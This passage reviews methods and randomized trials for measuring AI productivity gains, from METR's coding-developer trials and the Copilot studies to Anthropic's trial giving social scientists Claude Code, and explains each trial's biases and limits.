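Economists deal with new products by estimating a reservation price, the price just high enough that nobody would buy. The equivalent for a task is the time at which a person would no longer bother to do it. Suppose someone spends seven hours on work that AI doesn't affect and one hour on an app that would have taken 200 hours by hand. Uplift on new tasks is 207 ÷ 8, or about 26. If the person would have given up on any app that took more than three hours, replacing the 200 with 3 lowers the figure to 10 ÷ 8 = 1.25. The uplift in value then lies between 1 and 1.25. The three hours are a guess, but probably a much better guide to the app's value than the 200.

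### Time shares from before and after AI

Many estimates combine a speedup with the share of working time it applies to, as in "AI makes me five times as fast on 10% of my work", instead of listing tasks. *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory* (Cunningham, 2026) works out how much more a person produces in that case. The answer depends on how readily people move their time towards the tasks that AI speeds up, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution, ε. When ε is 0, people need the tasks in fixed proportions, so the slow tasks limit how much more they can produce. When ε is 1, people keep spending the same share of their time on each kind of task, as in the worked example. When ε is above 1, they shift time towards the faster tasks.

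If *s* is the share of time before AI and β is the speed factor on those tasks, output rises by a factor of

((1 − s) + s × β^(ε − 1))^(1 ÷ (ε − 1))

or, when ε is exactly 1, by β^s. For the claim above, Cunningham's results are:

| Elasticity | Gain if the 10% is from before AI | Gain if the 10% is from after AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.7% | 40.0% |
| 0.5 | 12.0% | 26.2% |
| 1 | 17.5% | 17.5% |
| 2 | 40.0% | 8.7% |
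| Perfect substitutes | 400% | Cannot occur |

(With perfect substitutes, people would spend all their time on the faster task, so its share after AI couldn't be 10%.)

One can calculate the uplift on old tasks (1.087 whatever the elasticity) from a share measured before AI, and the uplift on new tasks (1.4) from a share measured after AI. To calculate the uplift in value from either share, one must also know how people shifted their time.

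A common shortcut is Hulten's theorem, which multiplies the time share by the natural logarithm of the speed factor to get the rise in the logarithm of output. Here that is 0.1 × ln 5, or about 0.161. Since e^0.161 is about 1.175, output rises by 17.5%, as in the middle row. The theorem is accurate for small speedups, and for large ones if time shares stay constant. If people shift time towards the faster tasks, it underestimates the gain when the share is from before AI and overestimates it when the share is from after. Cunningham states this rule for an even simpler shortcut, s × (β − 1), but the table contradicts it. With a share from before AI, the simpler shortcut gives 40% at every elasticity, far above the correct 17.5% at an elasticity of 1.

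In one of Cunningham's examples, someone spends five minutes a day using ChatGPT for literature reviews that would take eight hours by hand. Without AI, their eight-hour day of work would take nearly 16 hours, so the uplift on new tasks is 1.99. If they also spent five minutes a day on such reviews before AI, the uplift on old tasks is only 1.01, and by Cunningham's formula the uplift in value is about 1.05. The geometric mean of 1.01 and 1.99 is 1.42, far above 1.05, so Diewert's condition that the two measures be close matters.

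The same difficulty affects estimates for whole economies. In November 2025, Anthropic had Claude estimate the time saved in 100,000 conversations, and the average estimate was 80%, a speed factor of 5. Anthropic applied the speedups to a standard US list of the tasks in each occupation and calculated that AI could add 1.8% a year to labour productivity growth for a decade. The shares of working time assigned to each task described work before AI, which would normally make the estimate too low. METR thinks it is probably too high, because the speedups came from tasks people had chosen to bring to Claude. If "write memos" is a task on the list, Claude may make people five times as fast at the memos they now ask it for, but not at every memo they used to write.

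The share of work the estimate covers is also unclear. Cunningham's draft put it at around 25%, while METR's May note put it at 11% after weighting by wages.

*The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, 2026) repeated the calculation with the same speedups but different elasticities of substitution between the tasks in an occupation. The result was 0.7 to 0.9 percentage points a year at an elasticity of 0.5, 1.8 points at 1, and 2.2 to 2.6 points at 1.5. Each calculation still gave every task under one heading the same speedup, so METR's objection applies to all three results.

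### What a report has to state

In Anthropic's staff study, 132 engineers and researchers put their average productivity gain at 50%, without saying which tasks they had in mind. METR guesses that people who answer such questions think of their new tasks. But the Anthropic study usefully reports that staff would not have done 27% of their Claude-assisted work without Claude, which shows that the old and new tasks differ substantially.

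To show which uplift it states, a report has to answer these questions:

1. Which tasks does the figure cover: those people would have done without AI, those they did with it, or a list that somebody fixed in advance? (METR thinks the lists in its own trials fall somewhere between old and new tasks, and developers who withhold tasks change the list again.)
2. Does the figure compare times or values? If it compares values, who judged them, and in what unit?
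3. If the calculation uses a share of working time, does the share come from before or after people had AI?
4. How much of the work would people have skipped without AI, and what is the longest they would have spent on it?
5. Was the work as good as it would have been by hand, and did people work the same number of hours?

The person in the worked example could cover most of this in two sentences. Today's 16 A tasks and 4 B tasks took eight hours with AI and would have taken 20 hours without it, at the same quality. Without AI, the person would have done four of each today, which would take five hours with AI.

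## Randomized trials of coding assistants, 2022 to mid-2025

Randomized trials replace people's guesses with a measured comparison, but researchers still have to choose the tasks or the unit of output to count, and those choices differ a lot between the main trials of coding assistants. The trials from 2022 to mid-2025 also tested tools that are now obsolete, so their results are a poor guide to current AI. People still cite them, often as if they had all measured the same thing.

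### Set tasks

Peng and colleagues ran their trial in May and June 2022, just before GitHub Copilot went on general release. Three of the four researchers worked for Microsoft or GitHub, the companies behind it. The team hired 95 programmers, mostly from India and Pakistan, through the freelancing site Upwork and gave Copilot to 45 of them at random. The other 50 could use anything else, including web search.

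Every participant wrote the same toy web server, a program that reads a request as text and returns the right reply as text. Completion time ran from when a participant opened the assignment until their code passed twelve automatic tests, which they could see in advance. Pay fell from $160 for finishing within half an hour to $20 for taking more than two and a half hours.

The 55.8% time saving was measured only among the 35 people in each group who finished, which leaves out 10 of the 45 with Copilot and 15 of the 50 without it. If the people who gave up were mostly slow, the group without Copilot lost more of its slow members, and the true saving was larger. The task is a more serious limitation. Becker and colleagues point out that writing a basic web server is unlike most software work, and that the code probably resembles a lot of what models train on.

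In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues at Google (2024) started from the same task but looked for one closer to company work. In the summer of 2024, 96 of the company's engineers had to add a service that logs messages from a fictional product. They began with ten files and 474 lines of unfamiliar code, and also had to update the tests and build files. Half used three AI features in Google's own code editor, which completed code, adjusted pasted code and wrote code from a description. The other half switched these features off. Software logged the time the engineers spent in the editor and related tools.

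The engineers with AI took 96 minutes on average, 16% less than the 114 minutes the others took. The published estimate is 21%, because Paradis and colleagues analysed the logarithm of each person's time, which gives a few very slow people less weight, and adjusted for differences between the engineers. By chance, 44% of the AI group usually coded for five or more hours a day, compared with 28% of the other group, and such people tended to be faster anyway. The confidence interval for the adjusted estimate, converted from logarithms, runs from 40% less time to 3% more. Because it includes zero, chance alone could explain the difference. Paradis and colleagues nonetheless write in the abstract that AI "significantly shortened" the time, which is true of the unadjusted comparison but not the adjusted one.

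### Everyday work at companies

Set tasks leave out most of a programmer's job, including deciding what to work on. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) analysed three experiments in which companies gave randomly chosen developers access to Copilot for their normal work. The outcome was the number of pull requests each developer completed per week. A pull request is a proposal to add code to the shared codebase, usually after a colleague has reviewed it.

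Cui and colleagues report standard errors. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives these 95% intervals:

| Company | Developers | Period | Weekly pull requests with Copilot | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 1,746 | September 2022 to April 2023 | 27% more | 2% to 53% more |
| Accenture | 320 | July to December 2023 | 18% more | 19% fewer to 55% more |
| Unnamed electronics manufacturer | 3,054 | September to October 2023 | 54% more | 30% fewer to 138% more |
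| Combined | 4,867 after exclusions | | 26% more | 6% to 46% more |

The intervals are wide despite thousands of developers, because pull requests are rare and irregular. Before the experiments, developers averaged about 0.9 a week at Microsoft and 0.13 at Accenture. Most of the exclusions came from Microsoft's sample, where Cui and colleagues removed 208 people who weren't software developers.

The 26% is Cui and colleagues' estimate of the gain for developers who started using Copilot because they were offered it. The average gain across everyone offered Copilot was smaller, since many developers ignored the offer. At Microsoft, only 8.5% of those invited had signed up after two weeks, and reminder emails in February 2023 raised this to 42.5%. To see how the two gains relate, suppose 40% of invited developers take up a tool, and the invited group as a whole completes 10% more work than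 the group without access. If the invitation had no effect on those who ignored it, the 40% account for the whole difference, so their gain must be about 10 ÷ 0.4 = 25%.

When Cui and colleagues also used differences in when developers chose to start using the assistant, their estimate of the combined gain fell from 26% to 6% (interval 3% to 10%). They consider the lower figure less credible because developers who choose to start early may differ from those who don't. They also left out a second Accenture experiment, which the company abandoned after a layoff that affected 42% of the participants. That experiment gave a very imprecise estimate of 39% fewer pull requests, and including it would lower the main estimate from 26% to 21%.

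Becker and colleagues object that Copilot might lead people to split the same work into more pull requests, a problem that random assignment can't fix. Cui and colleagues think the size of a pull request stays fairly stable within a company. They also looked for signs of worse code and found mixed results. At Microsoft, reviewers approved about 10% more of the code they were asked to check. At Accenture, developers compiled their code 92% more often, but the share of attempts that succeeded fell by 17%, which may mean they were accepting suggestions and then testing whether they worked.

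Butler, Suh and colleagues (2024), in *Dear Diary*, ran a smaller trial at what they describe only as a large multinational software firm. Three of the four authors work at Microsoft. Engineers who had never used Copilot either got it for three weeks or agreed to do without generative AI. Everyone received a short diary to fill in each day, and the company's systems recorded their code changes, pull requests and working time during the trial and for six weeks before it. The final analysis of beliefs covered 35 engineers who started using Copilot, 29 who did without generative AI and 42 who already used Copilot.

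The company's records showed no statistically significant effect of Copilot on any of six measures. Three weeks is a short time to learn a new tool, and many engineers hardly coded during the trial because of meetings, planning or holidays. A quarter of the group without Copilot tried generative AI anyway, and a quarter of those with Copilot never used it. Butler and colleagues give no confidence intervals for these results, so readers can't tell how large a gain the trial could have missed.

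On a five-point scale, average agreement that AI coding tools are useful rose from 2.93 to 3.51, and average liking for them rose from 2.72 to 3.61. In the closing survey, 84% of respondents reported positive changes in how they worked. These answers are not evidence of more output, though Copilot may well have made the work more pleasant or helped in ways that the company's systems didn't record.

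### Handing the code to someone else

A coding assistant that saves its user an hour could add two hours to a colleague's later work if the code is hard to change. Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes of AI*, tested this in late 2024 with 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. In the first phase, participants added a feature to a small Java web application, with or without an AI assistant. In the second, new participants extended those programs without AI and could not choose which program they got.

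The second group took about as long and produced code of similar measured quality whether or not the first developer had used AI. Borg and colleagues conclude that any benefit for the next developer was at most small and highly uncertain, and they saw no consistent signs of harm.

Borg and colleagues randomized who extended which program, but not who had used AI to write it. To keep people from breaking the rules, they let those who already liked working with AI use it and had the others work without it. Differences in skill between these two groups could therefore hide a harm or a benefit, although one analysis adjusts for experience with Java. For the same reason, the AI users' 30.7% lower median time in the first phase is weaker evidence than a randomized comparison. The trial also covered a single handover of a small program, so it can't show what happens when a team adds AI-written code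 to a large system for years.

### METR's early-2025 trial

Becker and colleagues thought that earlier researchers had used artificial tasks or output measures that AI could inflate, so they timed real work. Of 51 open-source developers who expressed interest, they kept about 20 who had long experience with a large project, and 16 remain in the results. They excluded one developer for widespread cheating and two whose projects had paused.

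The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and were about ten years old. Each developer listed real tasks from their own project, splitting larger ones into pieces of two hours or less where possible, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. After the tasks were randomly assigned, the developers completed 136 with AI allowed and 110 with it forbidden. METR supplied the editor Cursor Pro and used a half-hour call to check that each developer could use its agent mode to make, accept and undo a change.

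Developers reported how long they actively worked on each task before sending it for review, including reading and testing, and how long they spent on changes the reviewer asked for. They didn't count time spent waiting for the reviewer. Most also recorded their screens, which allows a check on the self-reported times. For tasks with recordings, work with AI took 25% longer based on the length of the recordings and 24% longer based on the developers' own figures.

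About 27 tasks had not been reviewed by the end of the trial. For these, Becker and colleagues used the average review-related time for tasks in the same group. When they instead assumed an extra hour for each unreviewed task in one group and none in the other, tasks still took between 14% and 23% longer with AI.

The raw averages show a bigger slowdown than the published one: tasks with AI took 34% longer. But those tasks happened to be harder. Developers had forecast that they would take 116 minutes without AI, compared with 106 for the others. To correct for this, Becker and colleagues fitted the equation

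log T = α + β × AI + δ × log F + ε

where *T* is the time a task took, *AI* is 1 if AI was allowed and 0 if not, *F* is the developer's forecast of the time without AI, and ε is whatever the equation leaves unexplained. The time change is then e^β − 1. The correction does roughly what simple arithmetic would do, since dividing 1.34 by 116/106 gives 1.22. The full equation gives 1.19, or 19% longer, with the interval of 2% to 39% mentioned earlier.

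### Felt and measured speed

Before the results were known, Becker and colleagues collected forecasts from the developers and from experts who had read a detailed description of the trial. Afterwards they asked each developer how much AI had changed the time their tasks took.

| Source | Time change with AI | A one-hour task takes |
|---|---|---|
| 34 economics experts, forecast | −39% | 37 minutes |
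| 54 machine learning experts, forecast | −38% | 37 minutes |
| Developers, forecast | −24% | 46 minutes |
| Developers, afterwards | −20% | 48 minutes |
| Measured | +19% | 71 minutes |

The developers were quite good at judging which tasks would take long. Their forecasts correlated with the actual times at 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without. They also had some idea of where AI would help, since it didn't slow them down on the tasks for which they had forecast the biggest savings. But they were wrong about its overall effect, and after hours of using it, they changed their estimate by only four percentage points.

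The trial by Peng and colleagues shows a similar pattern. The average guess of a 35% productivity gain was the same among programmers who had just used Copilot and those who had only watched a one-minute video about it. In both trials, people's beliefs after using the tool were close to what they or others had believed without that experience. This suggests that people's sense of speed comes largely from their expectations.

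However, Peng's participants guessed too low and Becker's guessed too high, so an employer can't correct a staff survey by subtracting a standard amount.

One possible reason for the overestimate is that work with AI was easier, and developers may have mistaken the lower effort for speed. Screen recordings of 74 tasks show that developers with AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and searching for information, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting and checking output. One developer said it "felt like less effort", though another noticed no difference. Becker and colleagues treat this explanation as unproven. Lower effort might also be why 69% kept using Cursor after the trial, since someone could reasonably accept a slower method that is less tiring.

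### Explanations for the slowdown

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations by comparing subsets of tasks, labelling screen recordings and interviewing the developers. They found evidence for five:

- Developers were too optimistic about AI. Had they known it was slowing them down, they could have stopped using it.
- They knew their projects very well. The slowdown was greater on kinds of task they had often done before. On unfamiliar ones, AI could help a lot: a developer who had never used a particular feature of the version-control system Git estimated that working without AI would have taken three more hours.
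- The projects were large and complicated, and AI sometimes edited unrelated parts of the code.
- AI was unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions and spent about 9% of their time checking and cleaning up AI output.
- AI lacked unwritten knowledge about the projects, such as which odd-looking line had to stay for the sake of older software.

The evidence was against six other explanations for the slowdown. The slowdown was 24% among developers who used similar editors with and without AI, so an unfamiliar editor probably wasn't the cause. Labellers found AI use in only 3 of 54 recordings of tasks where it was forbidden, and found none in about 16% of recordings where it was allowed. The slowdown was 21% among developers who finished all their assigned tasks. Other ways of measuring time and other statistical methods gave similar results. Most developers used some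 of the best models available at the time.

For the remaining ten, the evidence was mixed or missing. Developers may, for example, have done more work when AI was allowed. They wrote 47% more code for each hour a task was forecast to take, but this could be due to chance (p = 0.16) or wordier code. Those who said AI had led them to expand their tasks were slowed less than the others, though they should have been slowed more if extra work explained the slowdown. Overuse of AI may also have contributed, since some developers admitted using it more than was sensible because they were in an experiment about it.

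These subgroup results are weaker evidence than the main result because the trial randomized which tasks allowed AI, but not which developers were experienced or which tasks were familiar. Becker and colleagues also warn that they had too little data to test so many subgroups reliably, and they call the analysis speculative.

### Criticisms and replies

A month after publication, METR (2025) wrote that it had tried to prevent predictable misreadings without distorting the findings. The paper lists claims that the trial does not support. The trial gives no evidence that AI fails to speed up most developers, or people in other fields. It also does not show that later models, better ways of using the same models, or much more practice wouldn't help in the same setting. AI may still have sped up these 16 developers on some tasks. METR has called the result a "snapshot" of early-2025 AI, and METR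 (2026) reports signs of time savings from its later trial.

A developer writing on blog.lmorchard.com objected to the "small sample, specific scenario" and added that the result contradicted a month of intensive work with AI. The second objection carries little weight, given what the trial found about developers' sense of their own speed. The first is partly right. The precision of the 19% estimate comes more from the 246 tasks than from the 16 developers, and most methods that account for similarities among tasks by the same developer give similar intervals, though one gives a somewhat wider one. But no statistical method can make 16 volunteers representative of all programmers. Becker and colleagues acknowledge that heavy users of AI may have chosen not to take part because they didn't want to give it up for half their tasks.

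Critics also suspected that the developers hadn't learned to use the tool. Only 44% had used Cursor before, although 93% had used language models. Becker and colleagues reply that the slowdown was similar for developers with and without earlier Cursor experience, and that it didn't shrink over the first 50 hours of use. The one developer recorded as having more than 50 hours was about 25% faster with AI, which fits the criticism. A second developer later reported making a mistake in the survey and having had over 100 hours. Adding that person, who was slower with AI, brings the estimated effect for the group with more than 50 hours to roughly zero. Two people are too few to show what long practice would do, so this criticism remains open.

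The METR researchers largely agree that the projects were unusual. They expect AI to do better in small new projects or unfamiliar code, and two of the five explanations they found support for depend on the setting. This limits where the 19% figure applies, but it doesn't make the measurement wrong. Goedecke, in *METR's AI productivity study is really good*, defends the trial for using then-current models when many studies still relied on much older ones.

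A subtler difference between the trials is how they paid developers. Peng and colleagues paid more for faster work, while Becker and colleagues paid by the hour. Becker and colleagues feared that a bonus per task would make developers cut corners or split up their work, and expected hourly pay to have little effect. They paid hourly both with and without AI, so this would bias the comparison only if it made developers more relaxed in one condition than the other.

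### What each trial compared

The trials answered different questions, so a slowdown in one doesn't contradict a saving in another:

| Trial | People | Task | Tool | Comparator | Outcome measure | Result and 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues, 2022 | 95 freelancers | One toy web server | GitHub Copilot | Other people without Copilot | Time until the code passed all tests | 55.8% less time (21% to 89% less) |
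| Cui and colleagues, 2022–23 | 4,867 developers at three companies | Whatever their jobs required | GitHub Copilot | Colleagues not yet given access | Pull requests per week, among those who took up the offer | 26% more (6% to 46% more) |
| Butler and colleagues, published 2024 | Engineers at a large software company | Whatever their jobs required | GitHub Copilot, for three weeks | Colleagues asked to avoid generative AI | Six measures from company systems | No significant effect (no interval given) |
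| Paradis and colleagues, 2024 | 96 Google engineers | One company-style logging service | Three features of Google's editor | Colleagues with the features off | Time in the editor and related tools | 21% less time (40% less to 3% more) |
| Borg and colleagues, 2024 | 151 participants, mostly professionals | Extending someone else's small program | None for the second developer; various assistants for the first | Programs whose first developer worked without AI | Second developer's time and code quality | No significant difference |
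| Becker and colleagues, 2025 | 16 experienced open-source developers | 246 tasks from their own projects | Mainly Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet | The same developers' tasks with AI forbidden | Active time per task, including changes after review | 19% more time (2% to 39% more) |

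## Randomized trials since coding agents spread

METR began its second trial in August 2025 to see how AI's effect on developers was changing. By then many open-source developers were using coding agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Ten developers from the first trial and 47 new ones contributed more than 800 tasks from 143 code repositories.

The design was much the same as in the first trial. METR estimates that tasks took the returning developers 18% less time with AI and the new developers 4% less, with a confidence interval for the new developers from 15% less to 9% more. The confidence intervals for both groups include zero.

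The new developers came from a wider range of projects, some of them small or recently started. METR's explanations for the first slowdown suggest that AI should have helped more on such projects, yet the estimated time saving was smaller than for the returning developers. This difference could easily be due to chance, since there were only ten returning developers and the interval for their result (38% less time to 9% more) contains the whole interval for the new ones.

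### The missing developers and tasks

Becker and colleagues called these data unreliable mainly because developers who didn't want to work without AI declined to take part, even though METR would have paid them for tasks they chose themselves. One participant compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to Uber.

If the people who did not take part were right about how much AI helps them, the trial underestimates the average saving. But they may be wrong, since developers in the first trial misjudged how much AI helped them.

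The case is stronger for withheld tasks. Between 30% and 50% of the developers told METR that they withheld some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. In the first trial, developers had at least some idea of which tasks AI would help with most, so the withheld tasks probably had larger time savings than the rest.

Leaving out even a few such tasks can greatly change a trial's result. Suppose the developer who avoided submitting jobs that would take two hours with AI and twenty without has one job like that, plus eight two-hour jobs on which AI makes no difference. All nine would take 36 hours without AI and 18 with it, a time change of −50%. If the developer submits only the other eight, the trial will show no effect.

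METR thinks selection affected a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the distortion. But the missing developers are probably the heaviest users of AI, who matter most for forecasting its effects.

The pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably pushed the estimate in the same direction, since developers were paid less to put up with working without AI. METR believes that higher expectations of AI did more than the pay cut to keep people away. METR changed both the pay and the pool of developers between the two trials while the tools improved, so nobody can credit better AI with the whole change from 19% more time to 18% less.

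METR judged four other problems less severe. They don't all point the same way:

| Problem | Likely effect on the measured saving |
|---|---|
| Some developers were less likely to finish tasks when they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of them | Too low, if they dropped the tasks that take longest by hand |
| Some attempted different kinds of task, ones that suit agents | Too high for the work they would have done before agents |
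| Code quality, documentation or tests differed with AI | Too low if the work with AI was more thorough, too high if it was less so |
| Some worked on an unrelated task while an agent was running | Either, depending on what they recorded |

Even careful time records can be ambiguous when a developer does other work while an agent runs. Suppose a developer spends 10 minutes instructing an agent, works on another task for 40 minutes, and then spends 10 minutes checking the result. The agent's task took an hour by the clock but 20 minutes of the developer's attention. If it would have taken an hour by hand, the change in time is 0% by the first measure and −67% by the second. The second figure better reflects the cost of the developer's time, provided that the interruptions didn't slow down the other task.

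METR calls its estimate a likely lower bound on the true benefit. That is reasonable given the largest biases, but some of the smaller problems or chance could have inflated the saving.

Without this background, "18% less time" would look like a simple reversal of the earlier slowdown. To use the figure, readers need to know who declined, what participants withheld, how much they earned and which minutes they counted. METR covers most of this and published the data, but it reports only that refusals became more common. A count of refusals would have helped outsiders test how much the missing developers could have changed the average.

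### Six ways to replace the design

METR listed six lines of research to pursue instead, each with its own weakness. One is a shorter, more intensive experiment, possibly with higher pay, which could persuade more developers to accept working without AI. But it would cover less of their normal work, and they might choose different tasks for it than they would in a normal week.

Another option is to randomize developers instead of tasks, so that each person uses AI for everything or for nothing. Developers would then have less reason to hold back particular tasks, but fewer would sign up, since they would risk losing AI completely. The estimate would also be less precise, because a few unusually fast people in one group could shift the result. Randomizing tasks largely cancels out differences in skill, since each developer works both with and without AI.

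METR could also give everyone the same task, as Peng and colleagues did in 2022. Participants then couldn't withhold the tasks that suit AI best, but the result would depend heavily on which task the researchers picked.

The other three options don't require a trial with people. Evaluations of what agents can do alone are relevant to productivity but don't measure how much a person gains. Surveys still rely on self-reports, though METR suggests combining them with records of how people spend their time. Observational data range from aggregate data, such as METR's figure that Claude Code wrote about 4% of commits (saved code changes) on GitHub, to records of individual sessions. In February 2026, METR published an analysis of 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from its own technical staff to find an upper bound on the gains.

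### One model against another

METR tried the fixed-task option in late 2026, but changed it so that nobody had to work without AI. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes the pilot, in which METR randomly assigned participants to work with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours to make the same script run faster. The script fine-tuned a model (trained an existing model further).

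People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. METR reports this as a speed factor of 1.8 (8 ÷ 4.4), which corresponds to 45% less time. The hours count active human time, which suits work with agents better than elapsed time does but leaves out the cost of running them. If Fable 5 used far more computing power while people waited, the speed factor would not reflect it.

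The design has advantages. Nobody had to give up AI, so enthusiasts had less reason to refuse to take part. Participants couldn't split up the task or choose an easier one, and the script's running time gives a clear score. The result is also useful to a research team that already has the older model and is deciding whether to pay for the newer one.

The factor of 1.8 between Fable 5 and Opus 4.6 doesn't show how much either model helps compared with no AI. Calculating Fable 5's speed factor over unaided work would require multiplying 1.8 by Opus 4.6's factor over unaided work, measured on the same task and for the same target. If people with Opus 4.6 were twice as fast as people without AI, those with Fable 5 would be 3.6 times as fast. If Opus 4.6 slowed people down as much as the early-2025 tools slowed METR's first group, to a factor of 0.84, those with Fable 5 would be only 1.5 times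 as fast as people without AI. Using a factor from another trial would not give a meaningful result.

The factor also depends on the target, because later improvements to a script are often harder than early ones. Suppose people with the older model cut a script's running time from 100 minutes to 52 in 4.4 hours, then need until the eighth hour to reach 50. A group that reaches 50 after 4.4 hours has a speed factor of 1.8, although its script is then running in only 4% less time than the other group's. If the target had been 52 minutes, the factor might have been close to 1. A report like this therefore needs to give both groups' results over the whole eight hours, as well as the time at which one caught up with the other.

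METR describes the work as a pilot and warns that its research notes get less review than its other research. The pilot also covered only one task, making code run faster. An agent doing that task can try something, measure the result and try again, so the advantage of a better model may be larger or smaller in research without such a clear score.

### Claude Code for social scientists

A third trial, outside software development, let the control group use any tools they liked. Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) reports that the company randomly gave 400 researchers access to Claude Code. After six months, they had started 14% more empirical projects (studies that analyse data) than the control group.

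The study began in March 2026 with 1,208 social scientists in the United States and Canada who work with quantitative data. Of these, 248 already used coding agents, so the researchers followed them separately (Faisal 2026, *Anthropic Gave 400 Scientists Claude Code*). Among the remaining 960 scientists, 400 received two months of Claude Max, a subscription that includes Claude Code, and 560 formed the control group. The subscription was worth about $200.

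*클로드 코드 받은 연구자, 프로젝트는 14% 늘었지만 논문 성과는 뚜렷한 차이 없었다* (송, 2026), an article on the Korean news site Wikitree, reports that the researchers assigned whole university departments either to get free access to Claude Code or to serve as controls. This presumably made people in the control group less likely to pick up the tool from a colleague. The group with access also received a tutorial. The researchers registered their outcomes and statistical models in advance, which made it harder to search for a flattering result later.

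The recruitment notice by Lyttelton and Wilmers, two of the three researchers, advertised the chance of free access to Claude Code. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026), which reports the study's first survey, warns that this may have attracted people who were curious about AI. But the trial excluded everyone who already used agents regularly. The 14% therefore applies to researchers who were interested enough to sign up but were not yet using agents regularly.

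### Projects and papers

The 14% comes from researchers' own reports of how many projects they started. They knew which group they were in, and those with a free subscription might have counted projects a little more generously.

The trial's count of papers included public working papers (drafts released before formal review) and journal submissions and resubmissions. The group with access produced an estimated 3.5% more papers, with an interval from 6.4% fewer to 14.5% more. Anthropic's summary says that the researchers "hadn't submitted or posted more papers". That claim is stronger than the evidence allows, because the interval doesn't rule out that papers rose as much as projects did.

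송 also reports Claude Opus 5.5's estimates of the papers' quality and of the effort a capable team with pre-2023 tools would have needed to produce them. The groups differed by 0.02 and 0.05 standard deviations, which is tiny compared with how much papers vary, and both intervals include zero. An AI grader may favour writing that AI helped to produce, but that bias would have raised the scores of the group with access.

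Six months is short for academic work. A researcher who starts a project in March may still be collecting data in September, so the extra projects could still become extra papers. They could also be marginal ideas, such as a dashboard for every dataset, that were worth starting only because coding had become easier. The trial would need a longer follow-up to distinguish these possibilities.

Coding may also not be the main constraint on most projects. Among researchers who didn't use agents, 56% said obtaining data was at least a moderate constraint and 49% said the same of writing, compared with 34% for cleaning data and coding. Of the researchers given access to an agent, 55% found coding faster or easier, but only 6% said they had more time to think or write. The team that ran the trial suspects, but didn't test, that a command-line tool encourages people to ask for code rather than for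 other help, such as finding a dataset.

### How much more AI did one group use?

At six months, 46% of the group with access used coding agents regularly, as did 27% of the control group. Many in the control group also used AI in other ways. In the first survey, 81% of respondents had already tried generative AI in their research. The recent papers that participants shared show the same overlap:

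| Step | Used AI, with access | Used AI, control group |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaning data | 34% | 25% |
| Analysis | 42% | 35% |
| Checking whether results hold under other assumptions | 39% | 28% |

The trial therefore measured the effect of offering Claude Code to people who could already use other AI and could buy an agent themselves. That effect is useful to know for a university considering paying for subscriptions. As in the Copilot trials, it differs from how much the tool helps those who use it.

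When two groups differ little in how many people use an agent, the difference in their output can be much smaller than the agent's effect on users. Suppose an agent raises output by 20% for anyone who uses it regularly and has no effect on anyone else. If 46% of one group and 27% of the other used it regularly, average output would rise by 9.2% in the first group and 5.4% in the second. The first group's output would be about 3.6% higher than the second's, which is close to the estimate for papers.

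By the same arithmetic, agents would have to raise the number of projects users start by about 92%, which is hard to believe. Use at six months is probably a poor guide, because more of the group with access may have used Claude Code during the two free months and then stopped. A larger gap in use early on would mean a smaller effect per user. To calculate that effect, readers need to know how many people in each group used an agent throughout the trial, and how much they used it.

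Anthropic explains in a footnote that the first survey counted people as users if they used a command-line agent more than once a week, but not if they used agents only through general desktop apps. Some people classed as non-users may therefore have been using agents already.

### The sponsor and the early adopters

Anthropic sells Claude Code, so it had an interest in the study finding a large gain. Massenkoff, one of the three researchers, works there, and another, Wilmers, took a paid position there during the study while on leave from MIT. 송 reports, citing the researchers' disclosures, that the MIT Sloan School of Management funded the study and that Anthropic contributed accounts and computing for the analysis but no money. The recruitment notice by Lyttelton and Wilmers lists the Gates Foundation and Anthropic as funders. They may have counted the donated accounts as funding, but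 that doesn't explain why the notice lists the Gates Foundation.

These ties are a reason to check the researchers' choices, such as the grader and the outcomes. They are a weaker reason to doubt the result on papers, which Anthropic included in the summary even though it was inconvenient for the company. Preregistration also limited the researchers' freedom to choose among outcomes. Dropouts are unlikely to explain much, since 82% of the group with access and 79% of the control group responded at six months.

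After the free months, 31% of the group with access paid for Claude Max, compared with 14% of the control group, which suggests that many found it worth the money. It also shows that free trials gain Anthropic customers, whether or not they lead to more scientific papers.

The 248 early adopters started 24% more projects than the control group, submitted or posted 27% more papers, and wrote papers that scored 0.28 standard deviations higher on quality. Faisal notes that the researchers attribute this to selection, since people who take up new tools early may already be more productive. The first survey partly supports this explanation. Researchers at top universities were 40% more likely than others to use coding agents, and 39% of economists used them, compared with 6% of public health researchers. If the company had compared users with non-users and ignored these differences, it might have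 reported a 27% gain in papers, whereas the randomized estimate was 3.5% and not statistically distinguishable from zero.

### Comparisons when everyone has AI

All three trials were short of people willing to work without AI. Few who find it useful will give it up for long, and those who haven't tried it are quickly starting to. By the survey's definition, none of the 960 researchers in the social science trial used agents regularly at the start. Six months later, more than a quarter of the control group did.

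Papers take a year or more, so a longer follow-up would measure output better. But by then even more of the control group would be using agents, which would shrink the difference between the groups whether or not agents help.

It can also make AI appear to get worse as it improves. Suppose last year's agent made people 1.6 times as fast as working by hand, and this year's makes them twice as fast. A trial that compares the new agent with the old one would show a speedup factor of 1.25. Someone who takes both 1.25 and last year's 1.6 as comparisons between working with and without AI will conclude that the benefit has fallen.

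Trials could preserve the comparison with unaided work by paying people enough to work without AI, but the meaning of that comparison may change. A developer who has used agents for a year may be out of practice and take longer without them than before. The measured benefit of AI would then grow even if the tools stayed the same, partly because developers had lost practice. This measure would suit an employer who wants to know how much an outage would slow work. A forecaster comparing today's research with research before AI would need times recorded before people adopted it.

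## Differences between people, tasks and settings

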